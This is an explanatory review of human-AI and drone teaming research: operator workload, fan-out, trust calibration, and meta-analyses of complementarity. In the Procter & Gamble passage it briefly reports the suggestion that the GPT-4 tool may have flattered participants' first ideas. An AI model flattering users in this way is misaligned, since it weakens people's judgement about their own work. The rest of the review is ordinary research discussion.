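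Disclosing a program's confidence does not always improve decisions. About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). They rejected more wrong advice when the program was only somewhat confident, but they also rejected more right advice, and overall they did no better than students without this information. Part of the explanation is that if advice is right 60% of the time and there is no time to check it, the best policy is still to accept it. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Those pilots could do better by rejecting it, and the confidence display made them less likely to follow bad advice.

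A modest confidence score therefore helps only if it prompts people to examine the reasons more carefully, and the 2024 experiment found no sign of this. People's expectations of the program may have more influence. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each set of missions how reliable the program would be. Transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected the program to be less reliable, but not when they expected it to be highly reliable. They may have checked the reasons only when they already had cause to doubt the program.

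The timing of an explanation could also matter. Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that transparency can make people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it is correct, and that people rely on the advice less blindly if they have to think for themselves first. People also like the tool less when it makes them do this. The 2026 review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* concludes from 104 studies that transparency should help people judge when to rely on a machine without adding to their burden. The aim is sensible, but the review did not formally grade the quality of the studies, and requiring independent judgement every time would be a burden.

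In the flood search, a program could withhold its recommendation and reasons until the operator has judged the pictures, but only when it would recommend removing a building from the list. A drone that suggests a second look at a roof can give its reason immediately.

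## Workload and machines that monitor the operator

Even a good explanation takes time to read. Someone also has to check a machine teammate's results, monitor it, answer its questions and switch to it from other work. A fifth drone would help the flood search only if its searching added more than was lost by giving the other four less attention.

Physical tasks are often the easiest to automate. Pilots and drone operators therefore keep most of the difficult thinking, as *I think, therefore I hit* points out. According to *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, managing an aircraft's increasingly sophisticated assistance systems can raise the mental demand on pilots.

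Switching between machines also slows the operator down. An operator who turns from a boat crew's call to a drone's blurred picture first has to remember which street the drone is on and what it has already found. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identified this reorientation as a source of delay but could not measure it, because their software recorded when a person selected a drone but not when that person understood the situation.

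Too little work can also cause trouble. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes how attention drifts during long routine monitoring, until a rare hazard demands a quick and difficult response.

### How many drones one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

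fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each flood drone can search for 90 seconds before it needs the operator, and each interaction takes 30 seconds. While one drone searches, the operator has time to deal with three others, so one operator can handle an estimated four drones (90 ÷ 30 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the interaction time. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed that it needs help. If a drone also waits 15 seconds for each interaction, the estimate falls to 90 ÷ (30 + 15) + 1 = 3.

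Even these numbers are upper limits. With four drones and no waiting, the operator is busy for all 120 seconds of each cycle and has no time to talk to the boat crews. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, 70% of the cycle is 84 seconds, enough for two drones but not quite for three.

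### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes identical machines that work independently. The flood drones take off together, so their batteries run low and their requests arrive at about the same time, which average times do not show. Waiting time also depends on the number of drones, so an agency cannot use waiting times measured with four drones to plan for eight.

Neglect time also depends on the robot's surroundings, its speed and the user's trust. Olsen and Goodrich note that more obstacles shorten it, and that a designer can lengthen it just by slowing the robot, which may achieve nothing useful. Users who distrust a robot step in sooner.

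In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. For example, a nervous operator might return to each flood drone after 45 seconds, although it could have searched for 90. The old formula gives 2.5 drones for this operator. An operator who leaves each drone for 150 seconds could rotate among six, but each would be idle for one minute in every three, so on average only four would be in use. When Perkins and colleagues tested their model, they found, as predicted, that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out.

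Cummings and Mitchell also had twelve people each supervise four simulated military drones, using one of four versions of a planning aid. Including waiting time lowered estimated capacity by 36% to 67%. People not realising that a drone needed them accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Participants whose aid predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but an aid meant to reduce workload can clearly take up attention.

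*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches the opposite conclusion about the limit. Its mathematical analysis and simulations show that when interaction and neglect times vary and different scheduling methods are available, the maximum team size always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate. The two results may be compatible, because good scheduling does not help when the operator has forgotten a drone.

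Commanding drones as a group avoids some individual interactions. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants steered a swarm either directly or through a helper robot that herded it like a sheepdog. Average workload ratings were lower with the helper (9.66 versus 11.87 on a 21-point scale), although participants still had to watch the swarm's shape and time their commands. However, Perkins (2025) found in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that group commands make individual machines harder to observe and direct. For example, a flood operator who sends all four drones east with one order may not notice that one has stayed behind.

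The number of machines can also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of drone swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. After a small decrease in swarm size, ratings were the same as or higher than when the size had not changed, as if the earlier effort lingered. After a small increase, they were the same or lower. When the size changed by eight or more drones, these differences disappeared, but accuracy dropped after increases.

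Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would move workload ratings further from the baseline, but the ratings moved less. They interpret this as a mental reset and suggest that designers might use large changes deliberately. That seems premature, because the interpretation followed a failed prediction and participants often described sudden large increases as stressful or disorienting.

### Why experienced operators hide strain

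Fan-out accounts for the time an operator spends on each machine, but not how hard the work is. Researchers usually measure that by asking operators to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index, which the helper-robot experiment used, combines ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. People fill it in after the work, so it cannot trigger help during a mission. Researchers can also add a second task and measure how much of it people complete. In an experiment that Olsen and Goodrich describe, people driving a robot did more mental arithmetic when the robot was more autonomous.

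Performance on the main task can reveal overload too late, particularly with experienced operators, who can switch to easier strategies as their workload rises. Rauffet describes Jean-Claude Sperandio's studies of air traffic controllers, who paid attention to fuel economy and delays when they had few aircraft but only to safety when they had many. Anyone who judged them by safety alone would have seen no change. Once operators have no easier strategy left, performance can fall suddenly, and the machine may have too little time to respond.

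Operator functional state, a term from the psychologist Robert Hockey, is a person's current capacity to do a task effectively, given its demands and the strain it causes. Rauffet estimates it by combining performance with signs of mental effort and changes of strategy. For example, the earliest warning that a flood operator is tired might be that they stop updating the map and calling the boat crews back, even though they still confirm every sighting within a minute.

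### From sensors to a workload score

In a monitoring system, sensors record the operator, a program classifies the recordings, and a rule changes the machine's help according to the result. Rauffet and his colleagues built and tested such a system in SUSIE, a simulator in which one person uses a swarm of drones to find and neutralise vehicles.

In the first experiment, 22 men aged 22 to 30 with video-gaming experience each completed ten minutes of easy work and ten minutes of hard work. An eye tracker measured their pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, and a chest belt measured variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to decrease. The software logged their actions, and they rated their workload every 90 seconds.

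Participants changed strategy more often in the hard part. Their performance rose when they switched to more effective methods and fell when they dropped tasks to save effort. Pupil size changed with difficulty but heartbeat variation did not, so the researchers left out the heart data. They combined the other measures into a five-level workload score, which agreed moderately with the participants' own ratings (correlation of 0.53).

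They also used machine learning to distinguish low from high effort using only pupil and heart data. The best program, trained on 13 people and tested on four others, was right 83% of the time, recognising 96% of the high-effort moments but only 55% of the low-effort ones. Programs trained for one person averaged 91% accuracy, ranging from 63% to 100%, but this was an easier test because the training and test data came from the same person's session.

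The many false alarms matter most when overload is rare. If the flood operator were under high strain for ten minutes of an hour, the program would report high strain for nearly all of those ten minutes, but also for about 23 of the other 50. About 70% of its alarm time would be false. The simulator room also had constant lighting, whereas sunlight through a window would change the size of the operator's pupils regardless of workload.

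### When more effort means two different things

Another of Rauffet's experiments shows why effort is hard to interpret. Twenty male students used MATB-II, NASA's set of cockpit-like tasks. They had to keep two fuel tanks near a target level while pumps broke down, first as their only task and then alongside a second one. The researchers classified the students' behaviour using four modes of control described by Erik Hollnagel.

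| Mode | How the person works | Sign in the fuel task |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Plans ahead for several goals | Builds up a reserve |
| Tactical | Follows known rules | Stays near the target |
| Opportunistic | Reacts to whatever stands out | Acts just after a level goes out of range |
| Scrambled | Acts more or less at random | Lets levels go far out of range |

When a long pump failure made the task harder, only three of 26 tactical cases stayed tactical, while 19 of 23 strategic cases stayed strategic. Heartbeat variation fell as the task became harder, but the modes were easier to distinguish with a headband that used infrared light to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain. The headband's readings were lowest in the tactical mode, which suggests that this mode gave good results for the least effort.

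However, brain activity was higher both when people planned ahead and when they lost control. A machine that offered help whenever it rose would sometimes interrupt an operator who was coping well. Rauffet therefore recommends comparing effort with the demands of the task and with what the operator is doing. The modes are uncertain because the researchers inferred them from fuel levels, which partly measure performance.

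### Help that starts when workload rises

In the last SUSIE experiment, the machine automatically adjusted its help based on the five-level score, a form of dynamic function allocation. Twenty-four people carried out the same drone mission as in the first experiment. At level 4, the display flashed unread messages and search zones without drones. At level 5, the machine also marked reported vehicles on the map, sent drones to empty zones and locked on to vehicles by itself.

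These participants handled messages better than the first group, detected a larger share of the vehicles and followed the prescribed procedures more closely, but they were not significantly better at neutralising vehicles. They spent less time at level 4. Their time at level 5 did not change significantly, although the strongest help was meant for that state.

The comparison is weak because the two groups took part in separate experiments. Rauffet describes statistical tests for paired data, which suit repeated measurements of the same people, but the two groups were made up of different people. The workload score included performance and adherence to procedures, so it could have improved because the machine did some of the tasks, even if the operator was under just as much strain. Giving another group the same help at random times would show whether the timing mattered.

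Other trials give some support to adaptive help. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) describes an experiment in which brain signals determined whether a task was manual or automatic. The group that worked this way performed better and reported less workload than the control groups. In *SAHRTA* (2020), an adaptive system gave an extra tracking task to people with too little to do, which raised their workload as intended. But its sound alerts increased the demand on people's hearing. A cockpit guide in *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) instead adapts a language model's advice to the pilot's mental state.

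### Monitoring outside the laboratory

Programs that classify pilots' brain waves have done well in simulators. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* lists one that distinguished four mental states with 75% accuracy in a study of seven pilots, and another that distinguished three with 86% accuracy in a study of ten. But high accuracy in a small, controlled study may not carry over to experienced pilots on realistic missions. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes 14 experienced F-16 pilots who reported increasing effort during a simulated mission. Their brain waves, heart rate and skin measurements explained only 2.2% of the variation in the effort they reported.

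This is a serious problem for monitoring, because the performance of experienced operators is also the least informative. *Perceived workload and heart rate variability in elite military pilots* likewise cites findings that perceived workload can rise without a matching change in heart signals, particularly in highly trained pilots. For experienced operators, changes in strategy may therefore be more informative than body signals.

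*Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* lists movement, equipment and the cramped cockpit as obstacles to measuring workload in real aircraft. Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) nevertheless recorded brain waves from 22 pilots in actual flight, in *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression*. *One size does not fit all* reports that 12 seconds of data are enough for a continuous workload estimate, but presents the use of such estimates to switch on automation only as a theoretical possibility.

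### Pilots who direct drone aircraft

The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed jets. On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors are connected. Two designs are already in production, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force aims to bring the drones into service around the end of the decade and have at least 500 by 2032. It has not made clear how many each pilot would direct, but past proposals range from three to eight.

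The pilot also has to fly a fighter. Suppose this leaves half of the pilot's time for the drones, and each interaction takes 30 seconds. With three drones, each would have to work alone for two and a half minutes between interactions. With eight, each would work alone for seven and a half minutes, long enough for the enemy to change the situation completely.

Cropsey wants the controls to be as intuitive as a phone, whose simple screen hides complex electronics. A simple screen should help with routine orders, but a pilot whose drone misbehaves may need some of the detail it hides. He was offering a warning rather than experimental results, and he recommended testing the arrangements in simulation first.

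### Sudden handovers and privacy

Automatic help can disrupt the work. Suppose a flood drone takes over a district whenever the operator's workload score reaches level 5. The score then drops, the drone hands the district back, and the score rises again. A designer can prevent this by ending the help at a lower score than the one that starts it, and by keeping each change in place for a few minutes.

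Letting the operator ask for help avoids false alarms and surprises, but an overloaded person may not notice the strain or have time to ask. A reasonable compromise is to automate only help that does little harm when unnecessary, such as holding back minor alerts. The drone should ask the operator before it takes over a district, even though answering adds a little work.

Monitoring also raises questions of privacy and consent. Heart and brain recordings could reveal illness or stress unrelated to the drones, and an employer might use them to decide on promotions or to blame the operator for a missed survivor. Consent means little if an operator who refuses the sensors loses the job. The flood agency could delete the recordings after each shift, keep them away from managers and let operators refuse the sensors without penalty.

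A system can also estimate workload without body sensors. *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction* (Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues, 2025) does this using signals external to the operator. For the flood search, these might include the number of unanswered alerts and the tasks the operator has stopped doing. This avoids collecting medical information, but keeping a detailed log of someone's work is still surveillance.

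Rauffet warns that employers may use monitoring only to shrink teams while keeping workload just acceptable. The flood agency might see that the operator rarely reaches level 5 and assign four more drones. The operator would then have no spare capacity when two drones lost their links at the same time.

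## Trust, reliance and team performance

An operator with too many drones to watch has to accept some of their reports unchecked. That may be harmless or disastrous, depending on how reliable the reports are and which ones the operator still checks. Trust influences what the operator checks, but so do the time available, the agency's rules and the operator's confidence in their own eyesight.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

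John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in 2004 as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves that attitude. Reliance is behaviour, such as sending a boat to a flagged roof without looking at the picture first.

The three usually go together, but they can come apart.

| Case from the flood search | Trustworthy | Trusted | Relied on |
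|---|---|---|---|
| The detector works well, and the operator accepts its flags | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The detector is poor and the operator knows it, but has no time to check 60 flags | No | No | Yes |
| The detector works well and the operator knows it, but the agency requires a check of every flag | Yes | Yes | No |
| The detector works well, but the operator remembers one bad miss and searches all the video by eye | Yes | No | No |
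| The detector is poor in glare, but the operator has only used it under cloud | No | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who observed only the overloaded operator's behaviour would wrongly conclude that the operator trusted the detector. A questionnaire would reveal the lack of trust, but not that the operator was still sending boats to heaps of clothes.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand, not just on average. Suppose three quarters of the pictures are taken in shade and the rest in glare, and the detector is right about 96% of those in shade and 72% of those in glare. Its average is 90%, but an operator who always expects 90% checks too little in glare and too much in shade. Lee and See used the term "specificity" for how far a person's trust varies between parts of a system and between situations.

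Parasuraman and Riley named the two resulting errors in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when the operator stops looking at pictures taken in glare. Disuse is relying on it too little, as when someone silences an alarm after a run of false ones. They also used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a function without considering how this affects the people who work with it.

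The two rates from the transparency experiments can reveal these errors. According to Rauffet, a low hit rate (how often operators accept correct advice) indicates disuse, and a low correct rejection rate indicates misuse.

These rates measure results, which can differ from good judgement. An operator who sensibly accepts everything because there is no time to check has a correct rejection rate of zero, but it would be unfair to call that misuse. To judge whether an operator relied on a machine sensibly, researchers also need to know what the operator could have found out in time.

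### Trust in ability and trust in intentions

Rauffet separates trust based on performance from trust based on a social relation. People with performance-based trust rely on a machine because it seems reliable or they can understand it, while those with relation-based trust rely on it because it seems sympathetic or seems to know how to cooperate. Choudhuri and colleagues build on Mayer and colleagues' model of trust between people, which bases trust on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability corresponds roughly to performance-based trust, and the other two to relation-based trust.

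Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, similarly distinguish cognitive from affective trust. They expect cognitive trust to grow when members see that the team can do more together, and affective trust to grow when members see one another keep working towards shared goals.

Gupta and colleagues point out that AI agents are designed systems, which may serve their designers' goals, such as profit, as well as the team's. For example, a manufacturer might tune a drone's detector to raise few false alarms because customers complain about them, even though it then misses more people. An operator deciding whether to trust the drone would do better to consider what the manufacturer optimised than whether the drone is benevolent.

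Researchers can ask people directly about either kind of trust, or infer it from behaviour.

| Measure | What researchers record | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How much people report trusting the machine | People may not act on what they report |
| Intervention | How often the person takes over a task from the machine | A busy person may leave a distrusted machine alone |
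| Delegation | Whether the person gives a task to a machine or to another human | The person may choose whoever is free |
| Advice taking | Whether the person accepts a recommendation | The person may have reached the same answer anyway |

Advice taking is most informative when people give their own answer before they see the machine's, because if they then switch, the advice probably caused it. Behavioural measures mostly concern performance-based trust, and relation-based trust is harder to observe. A friendlier voice might raise a drone's scores on a trust questionnaire without improving its detector, so a designer who tries to maximise trust could easily make reliance worse.

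### When a human check improves on the machine

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a person, and the operator accepts or rejects each answer. Rejecting an answer reverses it. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is right, *h* the share of its right answers that the operator accepts, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that the operator rejects. The team is right when the operator accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one:

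team accuracy = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*r*

The machine alone has accuracy *p*, so the team does better only if:

*r* > *p*(1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

The operator has to correct more answers than they spoil. The table shows what this requires for 1,000 pictures if the operator accepts 95% of right answers (*h* = 0.95).

| Machine's accuracy | Right answers the operator spoils | Wrong answers available to correct | Share of wrong answers the operator must catch |
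|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 200 | More than 20% |
| 90% | 45 | 100 | More than 45% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | More than 95% |
| 98% | 49 | 20 | Impossible |

Suppose an operator accepts 95% of a machine's correct answers (*h* = 0.95). If the machine is 98% accurate, then in every 1,000 answers the operator rejects 49 correct ones and has only 20 wrong ones to fix. Even an operator who fixed all 20 would lower the team's accuracy to 95.1%. At this acceptance rate, the operator lowers accuracy whenever the machine is more than about 95.2% accurate (1 ÷ (2 − *h*)), however many errors they catch.

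An operator whose skill hasn't changed can therefore start to lower the team's accuracy when the agency installs a better detector. An operator who corrects half of the 98% machine's 20 errors must wrongly change fewer than ten of its 980 right answers to improve on the machine. This requires accepting about 99% of the right answers, and few people can judge blurred pictures of roofs that consistently.

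The formula also shows why two common policies gain nothing. If the operator accepts everything, *h* = 1 and *r* = 0, so the team is exactly as accurate as the machine. An operator who always follows their own judgement makes the team exactly as accurate as they are alone. To do better than both, the operator has to defer to the machine when it is more likely than they are to be right and overrule it otherwise.

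### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts every error equally, but a missed survivor is much worse than a wasted boat trip. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pictures show people, and a 98% accurate detector misses ten of them and flags ten empty roofs. The operator reviews only the pictures that the detector marked as empty, finds eight of the ten missed people, and wrongly sends boats to 40 empty roofs. The team makes 52 errors, compared with 20 for the detector alone, so its accuracy is only 94.8%. But eight more people get a boat, and any agency with enough boats would accept five more wasted trips for each of them.

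The operator can also check only some of the pictures. Suppose the 98% detector marks 50 of the 1,000 pictures as doubtful, and these include 15 of its 20 errors, so it is right on only 70% of them. If the operator reviews just those 50, corrects nine errors and changes two right answers to wrong ones, the team's accuracy rises from 98% to 98.7%. This works only if the detector's errors are concentrated in the pictures it marks as doubtful. If they were spread evenly, only one of the 50 would be wrong.

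Three other simplifications matter in practice. An operator who rejects an answer can ask the drone for another look instead of reversing the answer. With more than two possible answers, an operator who notices an error must still find the right answer. Finally, *h* and *r* may change as the machine improves. An operator who has seen several hundred right answers in a row may start accepting everything, which raises *h* but lowers *r*.

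### Better than the person, or better than both

Complementarity means that human and machine together do better than either does alone. Suppose the operator is right 70% of the time, the detector 90%, and the two together 85%. Comparing the team only with the operator would show a gain of 15 percentage points but miss that the detector alone is more accurate than the team.

Outperforming the person alone is a weaker result for a team than outperforming both the person and the machine. A team can do better than the person alone if the person just copies some of a better machine's answers and contributes nothing the machine lacks. It can outperform both only if the person and the machine each correct some of the other's mistakes.

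The weaker comparison is still the right one for some decisions. If the law or the agency's rules require a person to decide whether a building is empty, the agency can't use the detector alone and only needs to know whether it helps that person. But a finding that the detector helps should not be treated as evidence that people and machines are complementary.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

The main evidence on complementarity comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and found 106 experiments in 74 papers. From these they calculated 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, so that results measured in different ways could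 be pooled.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Against the better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People did considerably better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks was not significantly different from zero, and only 34 effect sizes came from such tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

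Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide naturally between people and AI because they combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do as well or better. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually had the final say. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22) but far from statistically significant.

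Team performance also depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (+0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. Both tasks used the same design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
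|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The accuracy formula implies that participants in the hotel task overturned at least 5% of the AI's right answers, even if they corrected none of its errors. In the bird task, participants must have reached the right answer in at least 63% of the cases that the AI got wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

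Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. This agrees with the mixed results of the transparency experiments.

The results varied greatly between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular team. The baseline is also slightly too high, because the better of two measured scores is partly due to luck. More importantly for drone teams, the meta-analysis excluded tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, so the flood search as a whole would not have qualified, although checking the detector's pictures would have.

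### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can calibrate their trust in a machine only if they find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most gave participants little chance to learn this. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

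| Condition | Effect against the better of the two (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. This may be why explanations had no overall effect in the original analysis, since most participants who saw them never learned which ones had misled them. But none of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations.

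They also note that complementarity is well documented when a formula statistically combines independent human and AI judgements. The two judgements therefore often contain different information, and much of it is lost when a person tries to combine them by looking at the AI's answer.

Feedback in the flood search would be one-sided. A boat crew that reaches a flagged roof can report whether anybody was there, so the operator learns about false alarms. But nobody visits the buildings marked as empty, so the operator doesn't learn about people the detector missed. An operator who learned from this feedback alone would come to think that the detector's main fault was false alarms. The agency could correct this by searching a random sample of the buildings marked as empty.

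Most studies are also too short to show how trust develops. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* found that researchers examined performance and trust more often than other aspects of human-AI teams, but it calls for more studies that follow teams over time.

### Evidence from generative AI

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself. In the run described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers. By October 26, 2026, they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

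| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same, although the AI is quite different. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of the research on working with generative AI cannot show complementarity. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the team's shortfall against the better of the human or the AI alone to −0.20, but it remained significant.

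Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different subtasks, measured against both the person alone and the better of the two. This supports the 2024 suggestion, which was then based on only three experiments. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over the person alone, unlike in the earlier analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap between studies.

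The automated method has its own risks. A second AI agent, from a different developer, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. The human checks were equally small. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when journals prefer striking results.

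The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably lags behind the best models of late 2026. Stronger models should help people more when people simply accept their answers. But the accuracy formula implies that complementarity will become harder to achieve if people keep reviewing every answer and overriding some. Consistent with this, *From testbeds to high-stakes work* cites an earlier healthcare review which found that AI often improves clinicians' performance, but strong complementarity is rare.

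### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The best-known field experiment on AI as a teammate took place at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2025) covers 791 professionals who spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

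Experts who did not know the conditions rated the proposals from 1 to 10. The table gives quality in standard deviations relative to the proposals of people who worked alone without AI.

| Condition | Quality | Chance of choosing their own best idea |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | About 50% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | About 37% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | About 37% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. When working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but with AI their proposals were similarly balanced. People who used AI also reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the task.

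Adding AI to a pair raised quality by about 0.15 standard deviations, but this difference was not statistically significant. Pairs with AI were more likely than individuals without AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth. They were also more likely to do so than pairs without AI, but that difference was again too small to be conclusive.

The results on choosing ideas are more worrying. Participants wrote down five ideas and picked one to develop. Those with AI identified their own best idea less often than pairs without AI, although their chosen ideas were still better because their ideas were better on average. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have flattered people's first thoughts, or that people understood ideas less deeply when the AI had helped to write them. Participants with AI were also less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, even though their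 work was better.

This is good evidence that AI improved the work of experienced professionals on a realistic task. It does not show complementarity, because no condition tested the AI alone. The omission matters because many participants submitted proposals in which more than three quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI. They may have contributed a lot through their instructions and checks, but if GPT-4 with a good standard prompt could have earned the same ratings, they added little to the quality.

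The proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long, and some evaluators may have mistaken length for thoroughness. Ratings of a proposal don't measure the work it creates for the next person. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of US desk workers in which 38% had received poor AI-generated work from others, and they estimated dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* also cites a laboratory study in which adding an AI to a team reduced the team's performance, even though the AI was better than people at its task. The researchers attribute the decline to lower trust and poorer coordination.

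### Four dimensions and four failing teams

Performance can therefore be poor for several reasons, which a single accuracy score does not distinguish. Rauffet proposes that a human-autonomy team must balance four dimensions: situation awareness, trust, decision accuracy and mental workload. He names a type of failing team for each dimension.

He adapted the names from *The Teamwork Model* (D'Angelo, Cervero and colleagues, 2019), which covers human teams in healthcare and does not mention machines. The same names refer to different failures in the two schemes.

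| Team | What it lacks, according to D'Angelo and colleagues | What goes wrong, according to Rauffet |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Members do not monitor one another, adapt or provide backup | The machine shares too little information, so the team may not notice a new situation |
| Rogue | The team works outside the organisation's rules and oversight | The work is badly divided or the machine intrudes too much, so the person is overloaded |
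| Incompetent | Members lack the skill, or the emotional or physical fitness, for the job | The person makes poor decisions about when to accept the machine's advice, often from trusting it too much |
| Pseudo | Members do not trust one another, communicate or put the team first | The person does not trust the machine and may be overloaded by checking it |

The meaning of "rogue" differs most between the two versions. In one it describes a healthcare team that ignores hospital rules, and in the other a drone operator who receives too many alerts. The pseudo team lacks trust in both versions.

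The scheme's main use is to suggest different remedies for the same accident. The flood team might leave a family in an attic because it removed their house from the search list. If the drone never showed that it had photographed only one side of the house, the team was blind and needs a better display. If the operator was answering 12 alerts at the time, the team was rogue in Rauffet's sense and needs fewer alerts or another operator. If the operator accepted the removal although the picture was obviously blurred, the team was incompetent and the operator needs training with feedback. If the operator had been rechecking every sound report and never got to this one, it was a pseudo team and the operator needs evidence of how reliable the detector is.

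Neither version of the model has experimental support. Rauffet presents his adaptation without testing it, and D'Angelo and colleagues derived theirs from research on healthcare teams and applied it to one case scenario. In that scenario, a surgical patient dies after receiving blood of the wrong type. An old label on the chart carried another patient's name, and nobody noticed. D'Angelo and colleagues classify the staff as a blind team because each member did their own job without checking the others. But the staff were also hurrying, under informal rules, to avoid running late, which might equally suggest a rogue team. If one accident fits both categories, two investigators could easily classify it differently.

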